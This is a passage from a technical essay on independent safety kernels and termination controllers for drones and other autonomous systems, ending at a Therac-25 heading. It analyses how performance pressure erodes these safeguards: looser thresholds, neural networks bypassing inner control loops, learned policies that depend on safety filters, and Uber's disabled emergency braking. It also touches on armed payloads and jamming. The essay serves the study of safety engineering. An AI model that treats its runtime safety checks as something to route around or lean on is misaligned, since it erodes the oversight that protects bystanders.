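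A clock can also help, as in the earlier example of a drone that takes off far from any boundary. If the last reliable satellite position was 3 kilometres inside the boundary and the drone cannot exceed 20 metres a second over the ground, it needs at least 145 seconds to reach the terminate boundary, 101 metres inside the outer one. The controller can let the drone fly for that long without knowing its position. But the controller must recognise when the signal stopped being reliable, which is difficult if the enemy sends a false one.

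After that, the controller has to end the flight or accept some risk of a violation, and the theorem on ambiguous observations rules out a better way to choose using the same readings. The NASA system of 2021–2023 landed the drone immediately when satellite navigation failed. It allowed a flight to an assigned landing point only if the flight controller reported healthy navigation. Landing at once is sensible on a closed test range, but in a war it would let an enemy bring drones down with a jammer.

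### The HORUS supervisor

Safeguard has two responses, a warning that the flight controller may ignore and a termination that may destroy the drone. HORUS, a prototype from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, adds a step between them. In *HORUS*, Figuet, Leibundgut and colleagues connected the prototype to two ordinary flight controllers, with the second on standby. Up to eight motor or servo signals from each controller pass through HORUS, and neither controller can reach those motors or servos any other way. Anderson's "always invoked" condition therefore holds for those motors and servos, but not for a payload that the builder wires elsewhere.

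If the drone leaves an inner area or exceeds a set tilt angle, HORUS switches to the second flight controller. If the drone then passes an outer limit, HORUS stops the propellers and triggers a parachute or another rescue system. The second flight controller only helps if it doesn't share the first one's fault. When both follow the same companion computer, a wrong waypoint from that computer will send both the wrong way.

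HORUS has three sensor units from different manufacturers, each with inertial sensors and a satellite receiver. It normally uses the middle of the three values, and if one unit is faulty, it uses the average of the other two. If more than one appears faulty, it cannot determine which readings are correct and triggers the rescue system. This protects well against a broken sensor but not against jamming, which can affect all three receivers at once. Under the voting rule, a jammer that disabled two receivers would stop the motors. A false satellite signal that shifted all three positions equally would pass the vote.

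In flight tests, HORUS switched flight controllers as intended when the drone left the inner area and when it tilted more than 20 degrees. Figuet and colleagues tested termination by dropping the device by itself, because a test in flight would have crashed the drone. The device switched flight controllers after 0.3 seconds of free fall and triggered the rescue output 0.3 seconds later. The evidence for termination is therefore weaker for HORUS than for Safeguard.

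The University of Southern Denmark's *WP3* project page describes a broader intermediate device, a lightweight module meant to sit between the flight controller and all other subsystems, including power, sensors, motors and payload. Such a module could close the gap that HORUS leaves at the payload, but it would need to be more complex.

### Two automatic terminations in Zurich

In 2019 Swiss Post was using drones from the American company Matternet to carry laboratory samples between hospitals. The drones had an automatic termination system that stopped the motors and released a parachute. On 25 January one of them came down in Lake Zurich after a short circuit had probably cut the power to its satellite receiver. IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019), from a postal industry association, describes the safety mechanisms as having "worked flawlessly". The Swiss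 Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) later took a less favourable view, because the drone had still been flying stably and a landing under power would have been possible in principle.

The second accident was more serious. On 9 May, about a minute after take-off, another drone of the same type stopped its motors and released its parachute about 100 metres above a wood. A sharp edge on the drone cut the parachute's rope, and the drone fell near a group of children playing. Nobody was hurt. STSB's *Final Report No. 2390* traces the termination to strong vibrations combined with a limitation in the flight controller's firmware. The investigators could not find the origin of the vibrations.

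The flight controller was a Pixhawk Cube running Matternet's modified version of ArduPilot's multirotor firmware. It had three inertial units, but this firmware could run only two parallel estimates of the drone's motion, each based on one unit. Software can identify a faulty estimate among three by finding the one that disagrees with the others, but it cannot do this with only two. Matternet had selected units 1 and 3 because they had agreed well in earlier flights, which the investigators considered reasonable. On the accident flight, unit 3 suddenly diverged from the other two and the drone began to swing violently. Twenty-two seconds later, the disagreement between the two estimates passed a threshold that Matternet had linked to the termination system, and the motors stopped.

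The parachute mechanism may have been separate, but its trigger depended on the flight controller, where the firmware version and one editable parameter partly determined when the flight would end. An independent termination controller would have made this decision with its own sensors. That might not have saved the flight, because all three units recorded increasing vibrations and the drone was already hard to control. The STSB concluded only that three estimates would have given the flight director on the ground more time to act.

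The accident also shows a disadvantage of leaving software unchanged. The firmware was based on a release from May 2017, and later versions could use all three units. A week before the accident, the flight controller's manufacturer had started to recommend using all three, but it did so in an internet forum, and at first only for units from a production period that did not include the one in the accident. The investigators advised manufacturers to list and date such bulletins clearly and send them promptly to operators. *SA 44* (2025), from the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), repeats this advice. If a safety kernel is never updated, people still need a reliable way to learn of its faults.

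STSB made seven recommendations, including a stronger parachute attachment, an audible alarm, a gentler impact and spare propulsion. The most relevant to termination controllers in general is *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023), in which STSB asks for a controlled end to the flight before the parachute opens. The flight director had no chance to intervene in either accident. HORUS's switch to a second flight controller is one way to provide that controlled end.

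The Swiss aviation office (FOCA) replied that European rules on operating procedures already covered the recommendation and that drone design was the European regulator's responsibility. According to FOCA's *SR 589* (2025), the investigators accepted the recommendation as implemented in November 2023. That status doesn't show that anyone changed the trigger. Matternet's list of changes, which the company describes as incomplete, includes a different choice of inertial units, two parachute cords and a louder siren, but no controlled landing before the parachute deploys.

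### When ending the flight is the danger

Terminations also happen when nothing else is wrong. In 2019, parachutes opened unexpectedly on two routine flights of a DJI Matrice 200 in Inverness. *DJI Matrice 200 V1, unexpected launch of ballistic parachute recovery system*, a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, gives vibration as the most likely cause of the first, because the parachute system was not securely attached to the drone. The investigators could not establish the cause of the second.

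Even a successful parachute landing carries some risk. The fully loaded Zurich drone would have hit the ground under its parachute with about 165 joules, about twice the 80 joules that many regulations use as the threshold for fatal injuries. Without the parachute, the empty drone could have reached about 11,000 joules after falling 100 metres, ignoring drag. Parachute landings also require a larger buffer in wind. Descending at 5 metres a second, the drone takes 20 seconds to come down from 100 metres, and a wind of 8 metres a second carries it 160 metres in that time. Civil containment rules balance these risks against the danger of the drone leaving its area.

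Where the drone comes down matters even more if it carries an armed payload. If the payload can injure people 50 metres from the impact, the buffer in the first example has to grow from 101 to 151 metres to protect people outside the boundary. This reduces the usable share of the square to 49%, or to 26% if there is also a position error of 100 metres. The larger buffer does not protect people inside the boundary, where the drone will fall.

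The safest time to terminate is therefore before the payload arms. After arming, the termination controller should first command the arming controller to make the payload safe, then wait for confirmation before cutting the motors. This works only if arming is reversible. The wait also requires a larger buffer, since a half-second delay at 20 metres a second adds another 10 metres.

The designer must decide in advance whether, if no confirmation arrives, the controller will drop an armed payload inside the area or let the drone fly on and perhaps cross the boundary. Both outcomes are bad, but over an empty field dropping the payload is probably right. Over the operator's own troops or a village, a controlled flight to a preselected empty place would be better, but this needs a working flight controller and a reliable position, and a termination controller exists partly for when the drone has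 neither. A soft landing can still be dangerous, because a parachute may lower the drone too gently to set off an impact fuze and leave a live munition hanging in a tree.

The confirmation signal also connects two otherwise independent controllers. If a fault makes the arming controller report "safe" while the payload is armed, the termination controller will cut the motors at the wrong time, even though its own code is correct. A one-way status line with separate patterns for "safe" and "armed", as Brown recommended for software, would reduce this risk. Engineers would still have to test the two controllers together, including when the drone reaches its boundary just as the payload arms.

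## How performance pressure moves work around the partition

Suppose a company flies 1,000 missions a month with a termination controller on every drone. In this invented example, the controller wrongly stops 3% of flights and prevents one accident per 2,000 flights. On average, the developers lose 30 missions a month to nuisance trips and avoid one accident every two months, so there are 60 nuisance trips for each useful one.

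The controller is worth having if an accident is worse than losing 60 missions, as it certainly is if someone would have died. But a nuisance trip produces a complaint, a log file and perhaps a broken drone, while a prevented accident usually looks like one more interrupted flight. If the developers removed the controller, they would complete about 30 more missions in the first month, with a 61% chance of no accident in that month and a 22% chance of none in the first three months. The company also bears the lost missions, whereas an accident may injure a bystander.

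Developers sometimes switch off a safety system, as Uber did with the factory emergency braking on its self-driving test cars. More often, they change something else for a good reason and weaken the partition as a side effect. The documented cases come from hobby and commercial flight controllers, a drone race, and mostly simulated cars, spacecraft and robots. None involves an armed drone, so any conclusion about armed drones is an inference, though they face the same pressure to be faster and lighter.

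### A faster signal to the motors

A multirotor's flight controller sends commands to electronic speed controllers, which drive the motors. The older method encodes each command in the length of an electrical pulse, usually one to two milliseconds. DShot, a digital protocol, sends each command as a number with a checksum. Sending it takes less than 30 microseconds at a common data rate, and builders don't have to calibrate the speed controllers. A two-way version also reports each motor's speed, which helps the firmware filter out vibration.

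For a long time, the coprocessor on many Pixhawk-type boards could not produce DShot signals, partly because it was slow and had little memory. Builders who wanted DShot connected their motors to the main processor's outputs instead, and some switched the coprocessor off. In a PX4 forum thread, *Pixhawk 6X cannot disable safety switch*, a builder who had done both could not calibrate the speed controllers. The firmware reported a problem with the safety switch, a button that normally blocks the outputs until someone presses it. With the coprocessor back on, the message disappeared but the motors still didn't turn, and nobody in the thread fully explained this. Switching off the coprocessor had apparently affected a safety function the builder wasn't thinking about.

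Moving the motors off the coprocessor breaks the "always invoked" condition, but the change was reasonable for most multirotors because the coprocessor could not have kept them in the air anyway. If the coprocessor had also enforced a geofence, a builder could have lost the geofence by choosing a better motor signal.

ArduPilot's developers later removed the incentive by bringing DShot to the coprocessor. The first version supported six of the coprocessor's eight outputs. Supporting all eight took a major redesign of its firmware, and a later version let four motors report their speed. When a builder turns DShot on in the settings, the main processor loads new firmware onto the coprocessor at the next restart.

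The motor commands can now pass through the coprocessor again, but only because developers rewrote the part that a partition would need to keep stable. This was a sensible way to maintain an input/output chip, but if the chip had held a safety kernel, each of these versions would have needed a new safety check, and the extra code would have made the kernel harder to analyse.

A termination controller can avoid this conflict by cutting the motors' power instead of intercepting their signals. NASA's wire cutter does this, so it works with any motor protocol, including future ones. A supervisor such as HORUS, which relays the motor signals, has to support each new protocol, or builders will have a reason to leave it out.

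### Networks that command the motors directly

In most drone software, the guidance code sends a target velocity, or a target thrust and rotation rate, to an inner control loop on the flight controller, which converts it into motor commands. This loop is a convenient place for safety limits. For example, it can limit the drone's tilt regardless of what the guidance code sends.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It replaced the conventional inner loop with a neural network that commands the motors directly, which TU Delft MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* presents as one of the drone's core new elements. The European Space Agency introduced such networks, according to *SkyDreamer* (2025), which describes a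 later racing system that also generates its own motor commands.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone. A companion computer processed the camera images, while the network ran on the flight controller and updated the motor commands 500 times a second. The network could take a motor from zero to full throttle in 2 milliseconds. The drone's best two-lap time was 16.56 seconds, and its top speed was 28.23 metres a second. The race does not show how much of this performance came from removing the inner loop, because the team had also developed new methods for estimating the drone's position.

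Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*. They flew six laps of a small course with two networks, one that commanded the motors directly and one that sent its requests to an inner loop.

| Time for six laps | With inner loop | Direct to motors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 17.14 s | 15.75 s | 1.39 s (8%) |
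| Real flights, average of five | 17.40 s | 17.35 s | 0.05 s (0.3%) |
| Real flights, fastest | 17.26 s | 17.09 s | 0.17 s (1%) |

The inner loop needs some spare motor power to correct disturbances, so developers have to limit the guidance network's commands, which slows the drone. In the real flights, most of the direct network's advantage came in the first lap, when the drone accelerated from a hover. The times in each group varied by 0.3 seconds or more, so the average gain of 0.05 seconds could easily be due to chance. The test drone was a consumer model with a flexible frame, and a racing drone might gain more.

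Removing the inner loop means that any limit it enforced no longer meets the "always invoked" condition. The network also runs on the same chip as the rest of the flight controller's firmware. It has only about 10,000 weights, in three layers of 64 neurons, but an engineer cannot check them line by line as Anderson wanted.

The stabilisation code also stops being the slow-changing part of the drone. Bahnam and colleagues used six networks during the competition, with different compromises between speed and reliability. The most reliable network completed 88% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the main time trial completed five of its seven.

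Both of its crashes happened because the accelerometers reached their limit of 16 *g* in hard manoeuvres and gave false readings. The team responded by replacing the readings with predictions from a model of the drone whenever the two disagreed too much. A separate termination controller such as Safeguard would not need the inner loop, since it measures the drone's position itself. But if it used similar accelerometers, the harder flying could disrupt its position estimate too, even though nobody had changed its software.

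Direct motor control was reasonable in an indoor race, where a crash mainly damages the drone. For a delivery drone, a gain of 1% or less in real flight would be a poor reason to give up a tilt limit. Bahnam and colleagues point out that such fast flight suggests military uses. An interceptor that must accelerate quickly towards a target could gain more from direct motor control than a delivery drone, but this is an inference from the race and the laboratory flights.

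### Looser thresholds

Developers can also reduce nuisance trips by changing a numeric setting. This doesn't change the kernel's code and may not appear in any release notes, so it leaves less public evidence than a new circuit board or a published algorithm. The builder in the Pixhawk thread had already used a setting meant to let the drone operate without its safety switch, and one reply suggested using neither the switch nor the coprocessor. These adjustments are ordinary on a hobby drone, and they show how readily people treat a safety function as one more setting.

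A simple model shows why a threshold tends to move in one direction. Suppose the controller in the opening example monitors a single danger score and stops the flight when it passes a threshold. The highest score in a flight is normally distributed, with the same spread for harmless and dangerous flights, but its mean is four standard deviations higher for dangerous ones. The developers start with a threshold that wrongly stops 3% of harmless flights, then raise it.

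| Harmless flights stopped | Nuisance trips a month | Dangerous flights missed | Average time between missed accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 2% | 10 years |
| 1% | 10 | 5% | 3.5 years |
| 0.3% | 3 | 11% | 19 months |
| 0.1% | 1 | 18% | 11 months |

The first adjustment saves 20 missions in the first month, but an accident it causes might not happen for years. By then the developers may have raised the threshold twice more, each time citing a clean record. By the last row, their changes have made missed accidents more than ten times as frequent.

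This breaks the "tamper-proof" condition, because the developers have changed what the mechanism enforces without touching its code. The change is sometimes reasonable. The first threshold may have been too cautious, and ASTM, in its practice for runtime assurance, asks designers to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. In the example, going from 30 nuisance trips to 10 could be the right decision if the accidents in question damage only drones.

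A better sensor often solves the problem without reducing protection. If it moved the two distributions five standard deviations apart instead of four, the controller could have one nuisance trip a month and miss only 3% of dangerous flights. But a new sensor costs money and adds weight, while changing the threshold takes a minute.

An army that loses attack drones to nuisance trips would have the same reasons to raise the threshold and would probably be less patient. A commander might also accept the risk knowingly. The danger is greater when a developer makes that choice for the commander in a settings file.

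### Letting learned software advise the safety layer

Some engineers have proposed deliberately opening the partition under stated conditions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for self-driving cars. Lui Sha, who helped develop the original Simplex architecture, is a co-author. The paper starts from a design in which a simple detector looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and brakes if the learned perception software has missed one. The detector has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road.

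In the new design, when the safety layer rejects an action, it can send the learned software the constraint that the action would violate and request another action. The car carries out the new action only if it passes the same check. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. If the check is sound, this exchange cannot introduce an unsafe action.

Passing information from the learned software to the safety layer is riskier. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane.

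The tests used a driving simulator, with ten runs per design in each experiment and a learned driver that failed to react to a parked obstacle. When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, the learned driver alone hit it every time, and both safety designs stopped every time. When the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane, no car hit it, but the older design completed the route in one run out of ten and the new one in seven. In a separate test of the messages from the safety layer to the planner, the car completed 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

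The improvement from one run to seven is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety by themselves, since the true collision rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions, which include working sensors and stationary obstacles.

The proof also restricts which learned outputs the safety layer may use. Let *M* be the function that the safety layer protects against, in this case learned obstacle detection:

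- The safety layer may use an output that neither feeds into *M* nor depends on it. Bansal and colleagues put lane detection in this group.
- It may not use anything that feeds into *M*, because one fault could then disable *M* and mislead the safety layer as well.
- They also exclude outputs that depend on *M*, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

Under this rule, a drone's geofence must not use the mission software's visual position estimate to check the guidance code, because the guidance code uses the same estimate. In a jammed area, it is hard to avoid relying on that shared estimate.

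Even a permitted output adds risk if it fails together with *M*. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone makes the car act unsafely, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle error without a safety layer, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both learned functions fail, the probability of unsafe behaviour is *f*₁ in the older design and

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

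in the new one. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but its size depends on the three values. If *f*₁ is 0.2, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, which are again invented numbers, the probability rises from 20% to 56%. Without any safety layer it would be 92%.

Obstacle detection and lane estimation could well fail together. They use the same sensor data, and in the experiment both were outputs of a single end-to-end driving model, so they probably shared much of its network. A fault in the shared part could affect obstacle detection and also reach the safety layer through the lane estimate. The rule against upstream outputs is meant to keep such faults out of the safety layer.

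The lane estimate also makes the safety layer less restrictive. Wan and colleagues showed that a kernel can safely let untrusted software remove actions from the permitted set, but here the untrusted software can cause the safety layer to ignore an obstacle it would otherwise have braked for. The design gives up part of the "tamper-proof" condition, because the learned software can influence the decision about its own actions. The lane detector also becomes part of the safety argument, which is no longer small enough to analyse completely.

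Bansal and colleagues state their conditions, which makes this a reasonable research design, but developers of a product would need to recheck those conditions after every update. For example, a new version of the learned model might use detected vehicles to infer where the lanes are, which would make lane detection depend on obstacle detection. The proof would then no longer apply, even though nobody had edited the safety layer.

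### Learning to lean on the filter

Developers often train guidance software with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. If a safety filter corrects the program's dangerous actions during training, the program may never learn to avoid them. It then performs well only while the filter is running.

To measure this effect, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 programs with and without several kinds of filter. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. During training, some programs lost a little reward whenever the filter intervened. The researchers tested the programs with the filter on and off. The table shows the average success rates for one learning algorithm and one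 kind of filter.

| Task | No penalty: filter on | No penalty: filter off | Penalty: filter on | Penalty: filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues concluded that programs sometimes become dependent on the filter. This depended partly on chance, because identical training with a different random starting point could produce a program that managed without the filter. Penalising the filter's interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. The programs that most consistently did well without a filter had trained without one and lost reward for breaking the limits.

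More recent work treats the dependence as acceptable or even useful. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could lead to a failure and leaves all others unchanged. They prove that a program trained with this filter can eventually do as well as the best safe program, provided the same filter stays in place after training. They recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available.

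In this scheme, the program receives the reward for the action the filter carried out, not the one the program proposed. If the filter replaces a dangerous proposal with a good action, the program loses no reward, so training does not teach it to stop making such proposals.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to competitive games, provided both players keep to safe actions. They trained four-legged robots to reach the opponent's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Their robots beat robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods in simulation, and the team also tested a real robot against a human. The benefit again depends on using the same filter in training and in operation.

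*Learning When to Act* (2026) tests a quadrotor that has to stay under control with as few commands as possible. The paper describes its filter as a safety floor that the learned program "can leverage". Without the filter and its penalty, the average interval between commands fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and one measure of how far the quadrotor strayed tripled.

None of this violates Anderson's three conditions. The mission software can come to rely on a filter that is tamper-proof, always invoked and small. The effect on safety depends on what the engineers assumed about the mission software. Suppose they expected it to try to leave the permitted area in one flight in 1,000, and the kernel to fail in one of every 1,000 such cases. If the failures are independent, the drone leaves the area once in a million flights. A new version that relies on the kernel to keep the drone inside on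 every flight raises this to once in 1,000 flights. Fuze engineers avoid the problem by assuming from the start that the software fails.

Guidance software can come to rely on a filter that gently corrects the drone's course, but not on a termination controller that ends the flight by cutting the power. The filters that cause the fewest nuisance trips are therefore probably also the easiest to rely on.

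Guidance software that depends on the filter performs worse without it, which gives developers a reason to keep the filter. But the dependence also means that a change on one side of the partition can require a change on the other. If engineers correct the braking value in the kernel, guidance software that learned to work with the old value may need retraining, so its developers would have an interest in delaying the correction.

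Some designs also train the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the task program's reward contains no safety term, and the filter is trained on recorded experience. That may be practical for machines too complicated for a formula, but such a filter cannot meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse and test it completely. A drone with one flat boundary can use the braking formula instead.

### Merging boards

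A separate safety device adds weight, which can greatly shorten a small drone's flight time. The Delft racing drone weighed 966 grams. The rugged version of Safeguard that NASA's engineers had in mind would weigh 230 grams, or 24% of that. The power a multirotor needs to hover rises roughly with its weight to the power of 1.5, so carrying the device would take about 38% more power and cut flight time by about 27%, which few makers of small attack drones would accept.

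If the separate board is a bare microcontroller with a few sensors and weighs 10 grams, the same calculation gives a loss of only about 1.5%. A manufacturer may care more about the money saved by merging it into the flight controller than about the weight. At an invented price of 15 dollars per board, a manufacturer of 100,000 drones would save 1.5 million dollars.

A merged design with a single firmware image fails the "tamper-proof" condition. A separate microcontroller on the shared board can still meet that condition if the other chips cannot reprogram it, but the two sides of the partition are then close together.

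Components can interfere with each other just by being physically close, as the Delft team found. The organisers had built the racing drones with long camera cables, which bent under high thrust and touched other parts, including a storage drive that produced electrical noise. In ten recorded flights, the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. Two of the flights ended in crashes, and in one of those the camera failed completely. A software partition would not have stopped the interference, because it did not reach the camera through software.

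Running the safety limits on the same chip as the guidance software is reasonable for a hobby drone's geofence, where the alternative may be no geofence at all. The case for sharing a chip is much weaker for an arming controller, because a small dedicated chip reduces flight time very little and a single shared chip would not by itself satisfy the American fuze rules on dissimilar devices. Manufacturers not bound by those rules can choose either design, and a buyer would have to inspect the circuit board and the update process to find out which one they chose.

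## The record of independent safety systems in aircraft, cars and machines

No public study appears to count how many armed drones have kept a separate safety kernel, or for how long. Makers rarely publish such details, and in wartime few investigators examine a drone that broke its limits. The nearest evidence comes from military aircraft, a self-driving car, a radiotherapy machine and factory machinery. Some of the safety systems in these machines have lasted for years, but developers or users switched others off, left them out of the next model or bypassed them with a spare key.

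### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

A fighter pilot who passes out in a hard turn or loses track of which way is up can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to working aircraft crashing into terrain. Earlier safety systems had not lowered the accident rate per flight hour, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The developers of a new system concluded that it had to be "nuisance free" and able to take control by itself.

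The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts an aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point from which it could recover, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 *g*. In Simplex terms, this manoeuvre is the fallback and the pilot is the unverified controller.

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that the system does nothing if the danger, or its ability to help, is uncertain. Constant nuisance trips may lead pilots to switch it off, and an unexpected pull-up can disorient them. The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

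Much of this depends on when the system acts. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 250 metres a second at an angle of 30 degrees. It loses about 210 metres of height while pulling up at 5 *g*. If the system started the pull-up one second earlier than necessary, it would act at about 335 metres. A pilot who planned to pull up at 300 metres would then get a nuisance trip, but would notice nothing if the system waited until 210 metres. Waiting leaves less room for errors in the terrain map, so the designers also need a height buffer, and a larger buffer causes more nuisance trips.

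Engineers tested this compromise in a 2010 project by flying more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, then adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres, height buffers and pilot's display, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Lyons, Ho and colleagues list "nuisance budget" among the keywords of their study of pilots' trust in the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its page is undated, so the current number may be higher. Defence Blog reproduces an earlier count of 9 aircraft and 10 pilots by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. According to the FAA project, the F-16 system has not had an accident of this kind since its introduction.

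Auto GCAS has lasted without the strict separation that Anderson wanted. The laboratory describes it as a software update, and the pilot can override it. It has probably lasted largely because pilots seldom notice it and because it saves the people who could switch it off.

The F-16 system's priorities suit some drone limits better than others. An arming controller that does nothing when in doubt leaves the payload safe, but a geofence that does the same lets the drone fly on and puts people outside the area at risk. A geofence designer therefore cannot simply adopt the F-16's order of priorities, although a similar effort to reduce nuisance trips would help.

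### Rapid software changes on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight software, including learned programs that fly mock dogfights. According to Edwards Air Force Base, its team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year. Breaking Defense reports that engineers can change the software after a flight and fly again within hours, while in most accounts of Ukrainian drones, software changes take weeks or months.

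In this type of aircraft, automatic limits can disconnect the test software and return control to the ordinary flight controls, and safety pilots on board can also disconnect it by hand. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and only later flew nose-to-nose passes against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed, the two aircraft would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot can hardly recognise a mistake and react in that time, so the automatic limits and the gradual build-up were essential.

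*AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article from the commercial flight company MiGFlug, says that the safety pilots never had to use the disconnect switch. It reports more than 60 test flights up to early 2026. Even if none of 60 flights required the switch, the true rate of needing it could be as high as 5% per flight at 95% confidence. The pilots may also have contributed to this record by ending manoeuvres before they became dangerous.

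Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes a later campaign of 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Recent tests combined software from outside suppliers with safety constraints and new hardware, and the team developed all this within three months.

The X-62A shows that a well-equipped test organisation can change flight software very quickly without an accident. The count of changed lines does not separate changes to the learned programs from changes to the limits around them, so it is not evidence that the limits stayed fixed. Unlike the X-62A, a small attack drone has no pilot on board to take over.

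### Exchangeable autonomy on collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. They use the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned set of standard interfaces and reference code. According to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, autonomy companies write the aircraft's behaviour, or mission autonomy, with a common development kit, and the aircraft makers integrate it with the flight autonomy.

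In February 2026, The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* reported the first results with software from two suppliers. General Atomics' YFQ-42A carried Collins's software, and Anduril's YFQ-44A carried Shield AI's. The Air Force's statement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, describes the flights as semi-autonomous. The YFQ-44A later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a single flight, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

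Switching mission software in flight is good evidence that developers can replace it without rebuilding the flight controls. It does not test whether those controls would contain bad mission software, because both programs presumably behaved well, whereas the attackers in the HACMS helicopter test were trying to break through. The Air Force also promotes A-GRA mainly for speed and innovation. A standard interface makes a partition easier to build, but someone still has to put limits behind it and keep them independent, and one company works on both sides of the interface when Anduril's software flies Anduril's aircraft.

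The slow-changing software can fail too. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, reportedly because of an autopilot miscalculation involving its weight and centre of gravity. Replacing the mission software would not have corrected that error. The accident resembles the earlier example of a kernel that brakes too late because it still uses the value stored for a lighter battery.

### Emergency braking on Uber's test car

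On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

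Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for switching off the factory system. Its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, so either system was likely to misread signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule, and it left the factory braking on.

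Because of nuisance trips, Uber separately decided that its own software should suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, which covered the preliminary findings in May 2018, similarly reported that Uber wanted to avoid erratic vehicle behaviour.

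The table combines the recorded timeline with a simulation in which Volvo estimated what its own system would have done.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software and operator | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Classification changes repeatedly, and each change discards her earlier movement | |
| 2.5 | Software expects a bicycle to stay in the next lane | Warning sounds |
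| 1.4 | | Automatic braking starts |
| 1.2 | Software recognises the emergency and suppresses braking | |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Operator takes the steering wheel | |

In the simulation, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

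Besides suppressing braking for one second, Uber had limited it to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, more than the time that remained. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles an hour. If braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour. Uber had accepted these restrictions in exchange for smoother driving and fewer false alarms.

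The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked away for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television programme. But Uber had removed or weakened the other protections and relied mainly on her. In late 2017 it had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars.

Uber had no separate safety division and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in its records involved hitting a pedestrian. As in the earlier model of rising thresholds, a long record without such a collision did not show how much protection was missing.

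### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

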